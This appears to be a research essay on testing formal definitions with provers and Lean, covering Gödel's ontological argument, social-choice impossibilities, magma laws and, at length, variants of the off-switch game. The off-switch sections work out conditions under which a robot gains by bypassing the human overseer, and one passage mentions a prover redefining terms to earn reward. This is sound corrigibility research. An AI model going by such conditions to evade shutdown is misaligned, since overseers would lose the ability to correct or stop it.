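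The collapse comes from another of Gödel's axioms, that a positive property is positive in every possible world. In the second world, the individual has the property of living in a rainy world, so this property is positive there. If it also had to be positive in the first world, the individual would have it there too, so it would be raining in both.

A program found the counterexample to the claim, and Benzmüller then proved in Isabelle that it works, with help from Anthropic's Claude. He blames the mistake on the temptation to drop possibility and necessity from the analysis, which risks replacing Gödel's argument with "a more manageable substitute". Choosing a definition because it is convenient carries the same risk.

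In October, Benzmüller (2026) published a larger comparison, *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, which moved all 30 files of the 2025 study with Scott from Isabelle to Lean. The files cover many combinations of axioms, definitions and background logic, and contain 294 theorems and 45 statements that the original study had refuted or left open. Six automated provers together proved 232 of the theorems within a minute each, and none of the other 45 statements.

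According to Lean's list of the axioms used, Scott's proof that God necessarily exists needs only one assumption about how possible worlds are related: if world B is possible from world A, then A is possible from B. The proof of modal collapse needs only the same assumption. Avoiding the collapse by switching to a weaker logic would therefore mean giving up that assumption, and Scott's proof would no longer work.

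Of the three projects, this one bears most directly on fidelity, because people have ideas about God, perfection and freedom that don't come from the axioms. The software can show that one version allows several gods and another rules out free choice, but it can't determine which is worse. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller leaves further investigation of the newer variants to theologians and philosophers. In *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse*, Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026) compare versions by a standard taken from Gödel, who thought of God as the maximum of positive properties. That standard is reasonable if the aim is to be faithful to Gödel, but someone who cared more about the God of a particular religion might choose another.

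### A million combinations of axioms

Suppose you will receive one prize from a set, but you don't know which and can't choose. Given your ranking of the individual prizes, how should you rank the sets? The question matters in the study of elections, for example, because a voter may have to compare one possible tie with another.

In 1984, Kannai and Peleg proved that when there are six or more prizes, no ranking of sets of prizes can satisfy both dominance and independence, two principles that seem hard to deny. Dominance means that a set improves if you add a prize better than everything in it, and gets worse if you add one worse than everything in it. Independence means that if you prefer one set to another, adding the same new prize to both should not reverse your preference.

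Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, automated the search for results of this kind. They first proved that, for axioms of a certain form, a ranking that works for many prizes still works if we remove some of them. So if no ranking works for six prizes, none works for more than six. The form matters because removing prizes leaves fewer sets to check, so a condition on every set still holds, but a condition such as "there are at least three prizes" might not.

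Even the small cases have too many rankings to check one at a time. Six prizes form 63 non-empty sets, which can be ranked in about 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ ways, allowing ties. Geist and Endriss therefore turned the axioms into a long formula with at most 4,005 yes-or-no variables, such as "this set is at least as good as that one". They used a SAT solver, a program that works out whether any combination of yes and no makes such a formula true, and it confirmed Kannai and Peleg's theorem in about five seconds.

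They then tested about a million combinations of 20 axioms from the literature, with up to eight prizes. If a combination was impossible, their program could skip every larger combination that contained it, and if it was possible, the program could skip every smaller combination within it. The search took about a day on one processor core and found 312,432 impossible combinations, about 30% of the total. These reduce to 84 minimal impossibility theorems, in which removing any one axiom makes the others compatible for that number of prizes.

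One of the 84 contradicted a published theorem. In 2000, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu claimed that a particular ranking was the only one that satisfied a set of four axioms. Three years later, Arlegi showed that this ranking violates one of them. The search showed that no ranking at all satisfies all four when there are at least four prizes.

The proof is short. Call the prizes A, B, C and D, from best to worst. An axiom of caution makes {B} better than {A, C}, and adding D to both sides gives, by independence:

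{B, D} is at least as good as {A, C, D}.

By a weak form of dominance, {C, D} is better than {D}. Adding A to both sides shows that {A, C, D} is at least as good as {A, D}. The fourth axiom makes {A, D} better than {B, D}, because A is better than B. Putting these together gives:

{A, C, D} is better than {B, D}.

This contradicts the first result. Each step is simple, but experts had believed the opposite.

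The whole list also shows patterns that no single theorem could. Every impossibility involves some form of independence, except for an obvious conflict between an axiom for liking uncertainty and one for disliking it. Independence is therefore probably the first axiom to question when trying to avoid these impossibilities. The search also found impossibilities that don't use dominance, although every earlier theorem that Geist and Endriss knew of had used it.

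People still selected the axioms, decided what a set of prizes represents, and judged which of the 84 results were interesting. One well-known axiom, that the names of the prizes should not matter, did not fit the formal language, so the search missed a known theorem that uses it. The search could also have missed impossibilities that first appear with nine or more prizes.

This project is less informative about fidelity than the work on Gödel. Each axiom is supposed to describe sensible preferences, so an impossibility theorem shows that at least one axiom is wrong or that our idea of sensible preferences is inconsistent. But the solver finds only the logical conflict, and people have to decide which axiom to give up.

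### Twenty-two million implications

The Equational Theories Project, led by Terence Tao, compared far more items, in this case laws for magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The integers with subtraction are an example. A law is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x.

There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use the operation at most four times. Asking, for each ordered pair, whether every magma that satisfies the first law also satisfies the second gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that more than 50 people worked on these questions from September 2024 and had answered them all by April 2025.

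A proof shows that one law implies another, and a counterexample shows that it doesn't. For example, subtraction satisfies the law x = y ◇ (y ◇ x), because y − (y − x) = x, but it isn't commutative, because 3 − 1 is not 1 − 3. So this law doesn't imply the commutative law. A magma that satisfies 100 of the laws and violates the other 4,594 refutes 459,400 implications at once.

Known proofs and counterexamples also settle other cases. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. If A implies B but not C, then B can't imply C, because otherwise A would too. Using such rules, and the symmetry between each law and its mirror image, the team needed to put only 10,657 implications and 586,925 non-implications into Lean, and derived the rest with programs outside Lean.

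About 37% of the implications were true and 63% were false. Automated provers found the proofs very quickly, but the counterexamples required many methods. The team searched small multiplication tables, tried formulas such as x ◇ y = ax + by, and built infinite magmas step by step. About two dozen cases needed custom constructions, and the hardest took months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. The language models available at the time helped write visualization software but rarely helped with difficult cases.

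The full map showed that 1,496 of the laws, almost a third, are equivalent to x = y. That law makes all elements equal, so no magma with more than one element can satisfy it. Some of the 1,496 look perfectly ordinary, such as

x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z)

Every known proof that this law is trivial originally came from a computer. Someone who adopted it as an axiom could prove many theorems without realizing they were all about a single element. Since one element satisfies the law, the definition is not quite vacuous, but it is nearly as useless. The 4,694 laws fall into 1,415 groups of equivalent laws.

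The map also includes about 820 pairs of laws for which every finite magma that satisfies the first law also satisfies the second, but some infinite magma satisfies only the first. Testing finite examples therefore can't reveal that these implications are false in general. One question about finite magmas, along with its mirror image, was still open in March 2026.

Two follow-up projects studied more restricted structures and found no such gap. *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (March 2026) found a finite counterexample to every false implication. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026), which covers associative operations, also found no implication that holds only for finite sets. So finite tests are much more reliable for some kinds of structure than for others.

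The project showed only how the laws are logically related, which is partly why volunteers could agree on when it was finished. It did not test fidelity, because the laws are not attempts to define an outside concept and so none of them can be a bad definition.

### Fixed lists and recorded failures

The algebra project included every law up to a certain length, and Geist and Endriss took their axioms from the existing literature. In both cases people fixed the list before they knew the results, so nobody could leave out a law or axiom because it led to an awkward conclusion. No similar rule generates every reasonable definition of a concept such as corrigibility, so people would have to choose which ones to include.

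Anderson and Fitting designed their versions of Gödel's argument to avoid modal collapse, so their success at that is not very informative. The link between the two versions is more informative because nobody designed it. The collection in Lean at least includes the failed versions alongside the successful ones.

All three projects also recorded refutations. If the algebra team had published only its proofs, readers would not have known whether the other 63% of the implications were false or not yet proved.

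The standard of checking varied. The algebra team checked both its proofs and its counterexamples in Lean. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (2026) describes a later competition, based on the project, with the same rule. A "true" answer needs a Lean proof, a "false" answer needs a magma that breaks the implication, and a correct guess earns nothing. In the Lean version of the work on Gödel, Lean checks the proofs, but the refuted statements have only a label recording that a counterexample exists.

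Refutations can also be much harder for machines to find. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) cites a test on algebraic laws in which automated provers found 110 proofs of implications but only four of the counterexamples needed to refute others. The strongest AI reasoning model in the test found no counterexamples. These cases are unusually hard because many of the counterexamples have to be infinite. But if refutations are also harder to find elsewhere, a half-finished comparison will contain too many proofs and too few refutations, even if everyone involved intends to report both.

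## What could comparing many definitions tell agent foundations, and what could it miss?

None of those three projects dealt with a concept from agent foundations. A good place to start would be the off-switch game, a small model of whether a robot would let a person turn it off. Its main theorem is short enough to check by hand, and researchers have already published several rival versions of the game.

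### How a comparison would work

A researcher who wants to know how much a theorem depends on its definitions could take these steps:

1. Write the theorem in Lean and split its definitions into clauses, such as what the robot knows and how the human makes decisions.
2. List reasonable alternatives for each clause, and publish the list before starting any proof search.
3. Give a prover the same budget for every variant, and ask it to prove the theorem or refute it.
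4. Record each result as proved, refuted or undecided.
5. Look for pairs of variants that differ in one clause and have opposite results.

These pairs reveal which clause the theorem depends on. The request to prove or refute also needs care, because people often tell a prover what to expect. In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) evaluated a public proving service after telling its agent that each statement was provable and that it should keep going until it had a proof. Those instructions are reasonable for a benchmark of theorems, but they would bias a comparison of definitions. The rules in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) would suit a comparison better, because AI systems could either prove or disprove each of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem.

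In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins compared definitions by hand on a much smaller scale. To measure how broad a species' niche is, he first listed properties that a good measure should have, such as giving a niche breadth of N to a species that uses N resources equally. Two formulas met his requirements, and he recommended reporting both because neither was the "true" measure. In his data on Puerto Rican fruit flies, *Drosophila melanogaster* had a broader niche than a species labelled X6 by one formula (14.4 against 13.9) but a narrower one by the other (10.5 against 12.0). Readers who saw only one formula's results would not have known that the ranking depended on the choice of formula.

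### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or defer, by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how much the human would value the action.

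For a simple example, suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game in a similar way, with a robot that is unsure which of two actions the human prefers. A rational human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is harmful. The robot's options are then worth:

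- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by deferring, because the human will stop the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the other options, whatever the robot believes. They also prove that deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot certain that the action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring, since it gets 10 either way.

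Real people make mistakes, of course. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. These are some other ways in which the human might decide:

| The human | Value of deferring | Better than acting when |
|---|---|---|
| Always decides correctly | 6 | Always |
| Makes the wrong decision with probability e | 6 − 10e | e is below 0.4 |
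| Approves a harmful action with probability d, but never blocks a good one | 6 − 4d | d is below 1 |
| Blocks a good action with probability b, but never approves a harmful one | 6 − 6b | b is below 2/3 |
| Approves with probability p, whatever the action is | 2p | Never |

In the second row, the human allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a harmful one with probability e, so deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. If the human gets three decisions in ten wrong, deferring is worth 3, compared with 2 for acting. If the human gets half of them wrong, deferring is worth only 1. In the third row, deferring is never worse than acting, since it is worth 2 even if the human approves every harmful action.

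Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mainly study a "noisily rational" human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. This human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. In the example, the good and bad outcomes are equally large, so this human gets both wrong equally often, like the human in the second row. The two would differ if the bad outcome were −1 instead of −10. With β = 10, the noisily rational human would then block the good action 27% of the time and approve the harmful one 48% of the time. A prover should work on the general theorem, because definitions that agree on one example can differ on another.

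### Which clause carries the theorem

The general theorem covers every belief the robot could have. Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and E for the average over the robot's beliefs. Deferring is worth E[π(U) × U] and acting is worth E[U], so

value of deferring − value of acting = −E[U × (1 − π(U))]

Here 1 − π(U) is the probability that the human blocks the action. Blocking a harmful action, for which U is negative, makes deferring more attractive, while blocking a good one makes it less attractive. So if the human never blocks a good action, deferring is never worse than acting, whatever the robot believes. But if the human might block some good action, a robot certain that it faces that action does better by ignoring the human.

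Full rationality is therefore more than this part of the theorem needs. The human can approve any number of harmful actions, as long as good ones always go ahead. (The other part, that deferring is never worse than switching off, needs the opposite: the human must never approve a harmful action.)

A researcher who mainly wanted a theorem could use this result to replace the rational human with one who sometimes approves harmful actions, call the new model more realistic, and still prove that the robot never gains by bypassing the human. But the proof would also cover a human who approves everything, so that the off switch never stops anything. People in charge of a dangerous system would probably make the opposite mistake more often and stop it when in doubt, which makes this definition less faithful than one where the human sometimes blocks good actions. The theorem fails under that more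 faithful definition. If the human blocks 10% of good actions, a robot certain that its action is worth +10 gets 9 on average by deferring and 10 by acting.

Changing one clause at a time would miss some failures. Suppose the original definition has an uncertain robot and a rational human. If we make only the robot certain, deferring is still as good as acting. If we only let the human make the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is still better, at 5 against 2 for acting. If we do both, acting is better. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same danger, that a robot too certain of what the human wants will have less reason to defer to someone it knows to be irrational. A full comparison has to include combinations of changes. With five clauses and three options for each, there are 243 variants, of which only 11 differ from the original in at most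 one clause.

Formal proof would be useful even for a theory this small. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues correctly conclude that a robot certain of the human's preferences should defer only if the human is rational. But the formula in their proof has its two cases swapped, so as printed it would imply that deferring is always optimal. Lean would have rejected the step from that formula to the conclusion.

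### What the human knows

In every model so far, the human knows whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that even a perfectly rational human may not be enough.

In their example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human's computer has either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

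| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and approving on version 2.0, where it is +2. This is worth 1 overall. The assistant can raise that to 1.75 by running the version 1.0 code without asking, since the worst result is −1, and asking only about the riskier code. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the human.

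Garber and colleagues also find that some obvious remedies can backfire. In some games, giving the human more information or the assistant less makes the assistant defer less often. They recover part of the original theorem by adding the condition that the assistant knows nothing relevant beyond what the human knows. Always deferring is then among the best policies.

Other researchers have changed other clauses. According to Garber and colleagues, Freedman and Gleave showed that the main results hold only if asking for human feedback doesn't reduce utility. In the example with the rational human, deferring is better than acting if asking lowers expected utility by less than 4. For a robot that is 99% sure the action is good, acting has an expected utility of 9.8 and deferring 9.9, so the robot bypasses the human if asking lowers expected utility by more than 0.1. By contrast, *The AI off-switch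 problem as a signalling game* (2025) changes how the human communicates and gets much the same result as the original. A robot facing a fully rational human never disables the switch, and one facing an imperfect human leaves it alone only if the robot is uncertain.

Researchers worked out these results one paper at a time over more than eight years. A prover could probably have settled most of them much faster, but only after somebody had thought of them.

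### What the proofs would cost

First Proof, a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, published its latest results and costs on 14 October 2026. Its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) consisted of ten problems that mathematicians had solved, in at most 12 pages each, but not yet published. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a system that makes many calls to several models, solved nine for $1,888. In the previous batch, the OpenAI model cost $117 and ProofCouncil $3,200, and each solved two fewer problems.

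This table shows what 243 variants would cost at the prices of three recent tests:

| Test | Solved | Cost per problem | Cost of 243 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, university competition problems | 670 of 672 | $0.17 | $41 |
| First Proof, GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | $3.60 | $875 |
| First Proof, ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | $189 | about $46,000 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra on open problems | 2 of 68 | up to $300 | up to $73,000 |

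Refutations can be cheap too. Eureka refuted ten faulty statements about computer programs for $0.26 in total.

These are only rough guides, because all three tests used set problems and none compared definitions. First Proof chose problems with known short solutions, but a claim about a new definition of agency may have neither a short proof nor a short refutation. First Proof also accepted proofs in ordinary prose, which about 30 experts graded. Formal proofs can take far more work. Epoch AI mentions an 18-page proof that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof relied on. Variants of the off-switch game would probably take relatively little work, but a theorem about agents that learn, plan and deal with other agents might take much more.

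### Who chooses the variants?

A researcher who hopes a theorem is true may unintentionally list only variants that favour it. The table of humans above is also biased, because it varies the human but never the robot's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead uses a small set of utilities to make the robot corrigible. One part of this approach tests whether the off switch still works, meaning that the robot would end up off if it waited and the human chose to switch it off. No list of humans, however long, would include this test. Researchers also disagree about what to prove about the robot. Garber and colleagues mention that Carey and Everitt formally defined four properties that one might want: obedience, shutdown instructability, shutdown alignment and non-obstruction.

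The best reply is to let other people add to the list, especially those who expect the theorem to fail. A sceptic who thinks a variant is missing can add it without persuading the original researcher that it matters, and testing it takes only one more proof attempt. Papers' own caveats are another good source of variants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested in 2016 that others might study a human who is unsure of the robot's plans, or add a second human. The list will still leave out any variant that nobody has thought of.

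### Undecided variants are not a random sample

Some variants will remain undecided, and these will probably differ from the rest. Ganguly and colleagues tested Eureka on 450 statements about random processes. It proved 97% of those that used only definitions from Lean's library or the benchmark's own shared files, but only 72% of those involving objects that the library does not define. The second group accounted for 93 of the 96 statements it failed to prove. An hour's search for a refutation of each of the 96 succeeded for only two, leaving 94 undecided.

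In agent foundations, the undecided variants would probably be the ones least like existing mathematics. If they were also more faithful, a summary that dropped them would leave out the most important cases.

Researchers can at least report how much the undecided variants could change the result. Suppose a prover proves the theorem for 20 of 50 variants, refutes it for 10 and leaves 20 undecided. The theorem is true for two-thirds of the settled variants, but for all 50 the share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. More attempts might narrow this range. When Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra extra attempts and larger budgets, it solved each of two of the Erdős problems in only one of three attempts.

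A prover also sometimes has to give no answer. First Proof introduced negative scores for wrong solutions to encourage this. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right.

### Reporting only the favourable variant

Nothing in the mathematics stops a researcher from comparing 243 variants and publishing only the one that worked. Statisticians have the same problem. When analysing data, they have to make choices such as which participants to exclude and how to group the others, and they can try many combinations before choosing one to report. In 2016, the psychologist Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results.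 They applied it to a published study of how women's menstrual cycles affect their religious and political views, and found that the results depended heavily on the choices.

Comparing definitions is much like the statistical comparison, and counting results can mislead just as easily. A theorem may hold for 90% of variants because it is robust or because the researcher padded the list with easy cases. Knowing which kinds of definition make the theorem fail is more informative than knowing the percentage. In the off-switch game, for example, it is more useful to know that the theorem fails whenever the human might block a good action than to know how many of the listed humans might do so. One advantage of comparing proofs over comparing statistical results is that a refutation comes with a specific counterexample that anyone can examine.

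Publishing the list of variants in advance is a weaker safeguard for proofs than for experiments. A scientist who registers a plan before collecting data usually can't know the results. But a researcher with $41 could run all the proofs in private, then publish a list of only the favourable variants as if no proofs had been run. Epoch AI complains that AI companies have disclosed little about the attempts behind their most impressive results in mathematics. Other people can easily rerun the comparison with their own variants, which is a better safeguard.

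### When every variant has the same flaw

If a theorem about corrigibility held for every variant on a long and honest list, that would seem to be good evidence for it. Levins made the general case in 1966, advising biologists to study a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share one biological assumption. If the models agree, the conclusion probably depends on that assumption and not on the simplifications. Scientists and philosophers now call this robustness analysis.

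He also described a result that failed the test. In a standard equation for population growth, species that can multiply faster have smaller average populations. The growth rate r in this equation controls how quickly a small population grows, but also how quickly a population crashes when it exceeds K, the number that the environment can support. Levins was sure that nobody had intended the second effect when they defined r. The result can be reversed by adding predators that kill a fixed share p of the population. The population then settles at

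K × (1 − p/r)

which is larger when r is larger. If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, the population settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5. The comparison had exposed an accident in a definition, which is exactly what one would want from a comparison in agent foundations.

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) were not persuaded that agreement between models is evidence of truth. Bycroft (2010) quotes their claim that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition" in *Going Outside the Model*. Levins (1993) summarizes their argument in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*. If we know that one of the models is true, then anything they all imply is true. But if all are false, or we don't know whether any is true, their agreement doesn't establish the conclusion.

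Levins replied that his models were partly true. They shared a core, C, and each added its own simplification, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C combined with each simplification in turn implies the result, and the simplifications cover every possible alternative, then C alone implies the result. If they cover only some alternatives, a wider range should still give us more confidence. The formula for the off-switch game covers every alternative, because π can describe any way the human's decision might depend on the action's value.

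This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't help if the core is false. Every human in the table plays a single round with a robot that shares the human's goals, so adding more humans would not show what happens when the robot's goals are wrong. Suppose the designers forgot about the harm, and the robot values the bad outcome at +1 instead of −10. It then values acting at 6.4 and deferring to a rational human at 6, so it bypasses the human.

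Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, disputes the intuition that it would be a remarkable coincidence for models to agree on a false conclusion. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, you probably weigh that much, because your weight causes the readings. A model's conclusion has no such causal link to the world, so its truth doesn't by itself explain why the models agree. Likewise, a theorem that follows from ten definitions of agency may only reflect something the definitions have in common.

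These criticisms weaken a comparison much less when it finds disagreement. If a theorem holds under one reasonable definition of the human and fails under another, it depends on which definition is used, whether or not either is true. Comparing definitions is therefore better for finding fragile theorems than for confirming that a theorem is solid.

### Who would read the results?

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, criticize it and use it elsewhere. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that there are already so many machine-made proofs that people don't have enough attention to sort the valuable results from the rest, and they call OpenAI's release of 722 papers "industrial pollution". They particularly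 worry about definitions. They say the possible interactions between similar specifications multiply so quickly that people have to work out what the original question's terms mean before they can return to the question.

A project that deliberately produces hundreds of similar definitions is clearly open to this objection. DeMillo and Lipton go too far in predicting that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems, since Anthropic had announced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem two months earlier. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't make definitions quicker to read. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) offers a reasonable compromise. It accepts that people decide together which theorems to believe, but argues that by 2026 they could trust Lean with the proofs and concentrate on whether the formal statement was right.

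Researchers can keep that work manageable by building the definitions from shared clauses. If reading one definition takes ten minutes, reading 243 takes about 40 hours. But if all 243 are combinations of the same five clauses, with three options for each, readers only need to read 15 options, which takes two and a half hours at ten minutes each. They can then turn to the pairs in which changing one clause reverses the result. If an AI system instead wrote 243 separate definitions, each with its own names and supporting code, somebody would have to read them all to find out how they differed.

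## How can a definition be tested before its theorems are relied on?

Tests of a definition range from a few lines of code to weeks of expert reading. The quick tests mostly catch crude mistakes, such as a definition that nothing satisfies. Running them first leaves reviewers more time for mistakes that only a person would notice.

### Settle the definition before the proof

The easiest precaution is to finish the definition before anyone looks for proofs. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a project that does this while putting the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work, into Lean. AI agents first write the definitions and theorem statements and leave the proofs blank. The statements then go through a series of checks, and people review the problems that an agent can't easily fix. Agents fill in the proofs only after that, with the statements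 frozen. The project also logs every correction to a statement.

*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) recommends comparator and a similar tool, con-leche, for enforcing the freeze. It also points out that reviewers need to read only the definitions that the theorem's statement depends on. As with Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a strange definition used only in the proof can't change what the theorem means.

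Freezing definitions stops a prover from redefining "divides" to earn its reward, whereas a penalty for changing the theorem only makes such tricks less common. But freezing preserves existing mistakes, so some projects allow changes and review them afterwards. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), AI agents could revise statements while proving them. Four experts then compared the Lean code for 20 papers with the originals and judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful. The other 21 had also compiled with no missing proofs. This is a good result, but the experts had papers to compare the code with. If an agent revised a definition of agency halfway through a proof, reviewers would find it much harder to tell whether the change corrected a mistake.

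Programs can also search for suspicious code with almost no effort. Lee and colleagues used one to find concepts defined as "True", for example. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes another, which compares each assumption of a theorem with its conclusion and flags pairs that share too many terms. The team wrote it after finding that one of its theorems assumed what it should have proved. This kind of scan could easily miss the built-in conclusion in the earlier Lean example about corrigibility, because that theorem mentions only a `CorrigibleSystem`, and a separate definition guarantees that the system obeys.

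### Find something that satisfies it

The next test is to find one thing that satisfies the definition and one that doesn't. For `CorrigibleSystem`, the first half takes two lines:

```
example : CorrigibleSystem :=
  ⟨fun b => match b with | .pressed => .stop | .unpressed => .run, rfl⟩
```

A system that stops when someone presses the stop button and runs otherwise satisfies the definition, so the definition isn't vacuous. But a system that never runs would also satisfy it. A better test is to ask for an example that people care about, such as a system that does useful work until someone stops it.

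We can test this definition by trying to write down a system that should fail, such as one that disconnects its own button. The definition gives us no way to describe that system, because the only actions are to run and to stop, so the attempt would show that the code covers only an easy case.

Finding an example can be a lot of work in advanced mathematics. Daura Serrano and colleagues had not constructed the Wolf spaces in Lean, but considered doing so more important than removing more of the unproved assumptions from their code.

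When nobody has an example, a cheaper check can look for signs of a contradiction in a finished proof. The vacuity check that Mei and Douglas use has four steps:

1. Take a theorem that already has a proof.
2. Replace its conclusion with an opaque statement, called `VacQ`, about which Lean knows nothing.
3. Run the same proof again.
4. If Lean still accepts it, flag the theorem.

If a proof works for a conclusion that Lean knows nothing about, it would work for any conclusion. The most likely reason is that the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. Here is a small example:

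```
theorem original (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : n > 5) : n = 100 := by omega

opaque VacQ : Prop
theorem check (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : n > 5) : VacQ := by omega
```

No number is both less than 3 and greater than 5. The automatic method `omega` finds this contradiction in both cases without using the conclusion.

The check came from an actual case involving the Fresnel integral, a function from optics that equals zero at infinitely many complex numbers. The reference work lists the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane by their distance from the origin and gives a formula for the approximate positions of the later ones. The Lean version's assumptions were instead that the list contained all these zeros and that their real parts kept increasing.

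No such list exists. The distant zeros lie close to the horizontal axis, and each has a mirror image close to the vertical axis, with a tiny positive real part. So no zero has the smallest real part, and the list would have no first entry, just as nobody can list 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on from smallest to largest.

This mistake had passed a back-translation test, in which one AI model translates the Lean statement into English and another compares the result with the original. The study's other AI judges also accepted it, and Lean accepted a proof. A review of the proof eventually revealed the contradiction. Mei and Douglas designed the check with this case in mind, so its success here is unsurprising. Their vacuity checks flagged 12 of 617 statements from research-level projects, and experts confirmed a defect in four of those 12.

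The check also misses vacuous definitions if the proof doesn't use the contradiction. The impossible definition from earlier requires a corrigible system to stop whenever someone presses the button and also to finish every task it starts. The proof that operators can shut such a system down needs only the first requirement. This proof would fail with an opaque conclusion, so the check would not flag the definition, even though nothing satisfies it. Someone who tried to find an example would soon notice the problem.

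### Try claims with known answers

Test theorems take more work, because somebody has to choose and prove them. Some should be claims that are false of the target concept. A vacuous definition passes every general test that should succeed, but it also lets us prove general claims that are false of the concept, such as "no corrigible system ever does useful work", and proving one of these is enough to show that the definition is faulty.

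*FaithformBench* (2026) describes a simple way to automate such tests. A program constructs the negation of each statement and gives both the statement and its negation to a prover. The result is "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive". For a test theorem, the researcher writes down the expected result beforehand and compares it with the prover's result. An inconclusive result is little evidence about the definition, since the prover may just be too weak.

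Good tests include awkward inputs, because Lean gives a value to many expressions that mathematicians leave undefined. For instance, it sets the square root of a negative number to 0. Mickus and Petkevičius show how this affects the inequality

√(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2

which normally requires a and b to be non-negative. Suppose someone requires only that a + b be non-negative. With a = 10 and b = −1, the left side is √(−10), which Lean treats as 0, and the right side is 4.5. Lean will accept a proof of this version, although part of it is about square roots that don't exist in the usual sense. A definition that refers to an agent's "best action" could have the same fault if it silently picked a default when no best action existed.

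Numerical tests can show that the original text is wrong. In one dataset, Mei and Douglas's numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled as correct, and reviewers found a defect in all of them. Most were accurate translations of false claims in the original text.

Pan and colleagues use basic properties in a different way, in a method they call definition grounding:

1. An AI agent writes the definitions for a new area of mathematics.
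2. An agent states a few basic properties of them in Lean, without proving them.
3. An AI judge reads the definitions and the properties, and predicts whether later work can build on the definitions.
4. If the judge thinks not, an agent revises the definitions or writes new ones.

The judge was tested on 80 sets of definitions from eight areas, and 50 of the sets were usable. Given only the definitions, it was right 65% of the time, hardly better than the 62% it would have scored by accepting every set. When it also saw the basic properties, it was right 85% of the time and flagged 73% of the unusable sets. This step cost about 11% as much as writing the definitions. Adding more advanced results did not improve accuracy further.

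Merely stating the properties can reveal that a definition has the wrong form. If a definition of a random process only allows finitely many steps, for example, nobody can use it to state what happens in the long run. But stating a property can't reveal that it is false under the definition. Someone who has defined "even" as "multiple of 4" can still write "6 is even" in Lean, and will discover the mistake only by trying to prove that statement.

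The results are also somewhat circular because the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the judge and as the agent whose difficulties determined which definitions counted as unusable. Pan and colleagues checked 20 of those difficulties by hand and found them genuine, but the model could still have missed some problems in both roles.

Pan and colleagues also rewrote the textbook definitions to spell out hidden assumptions and edge cases, which raised the share of usable sets from 40% to 77.5%. Carnap similarly advised clarifying a vague concept informally before constructing an exact one.

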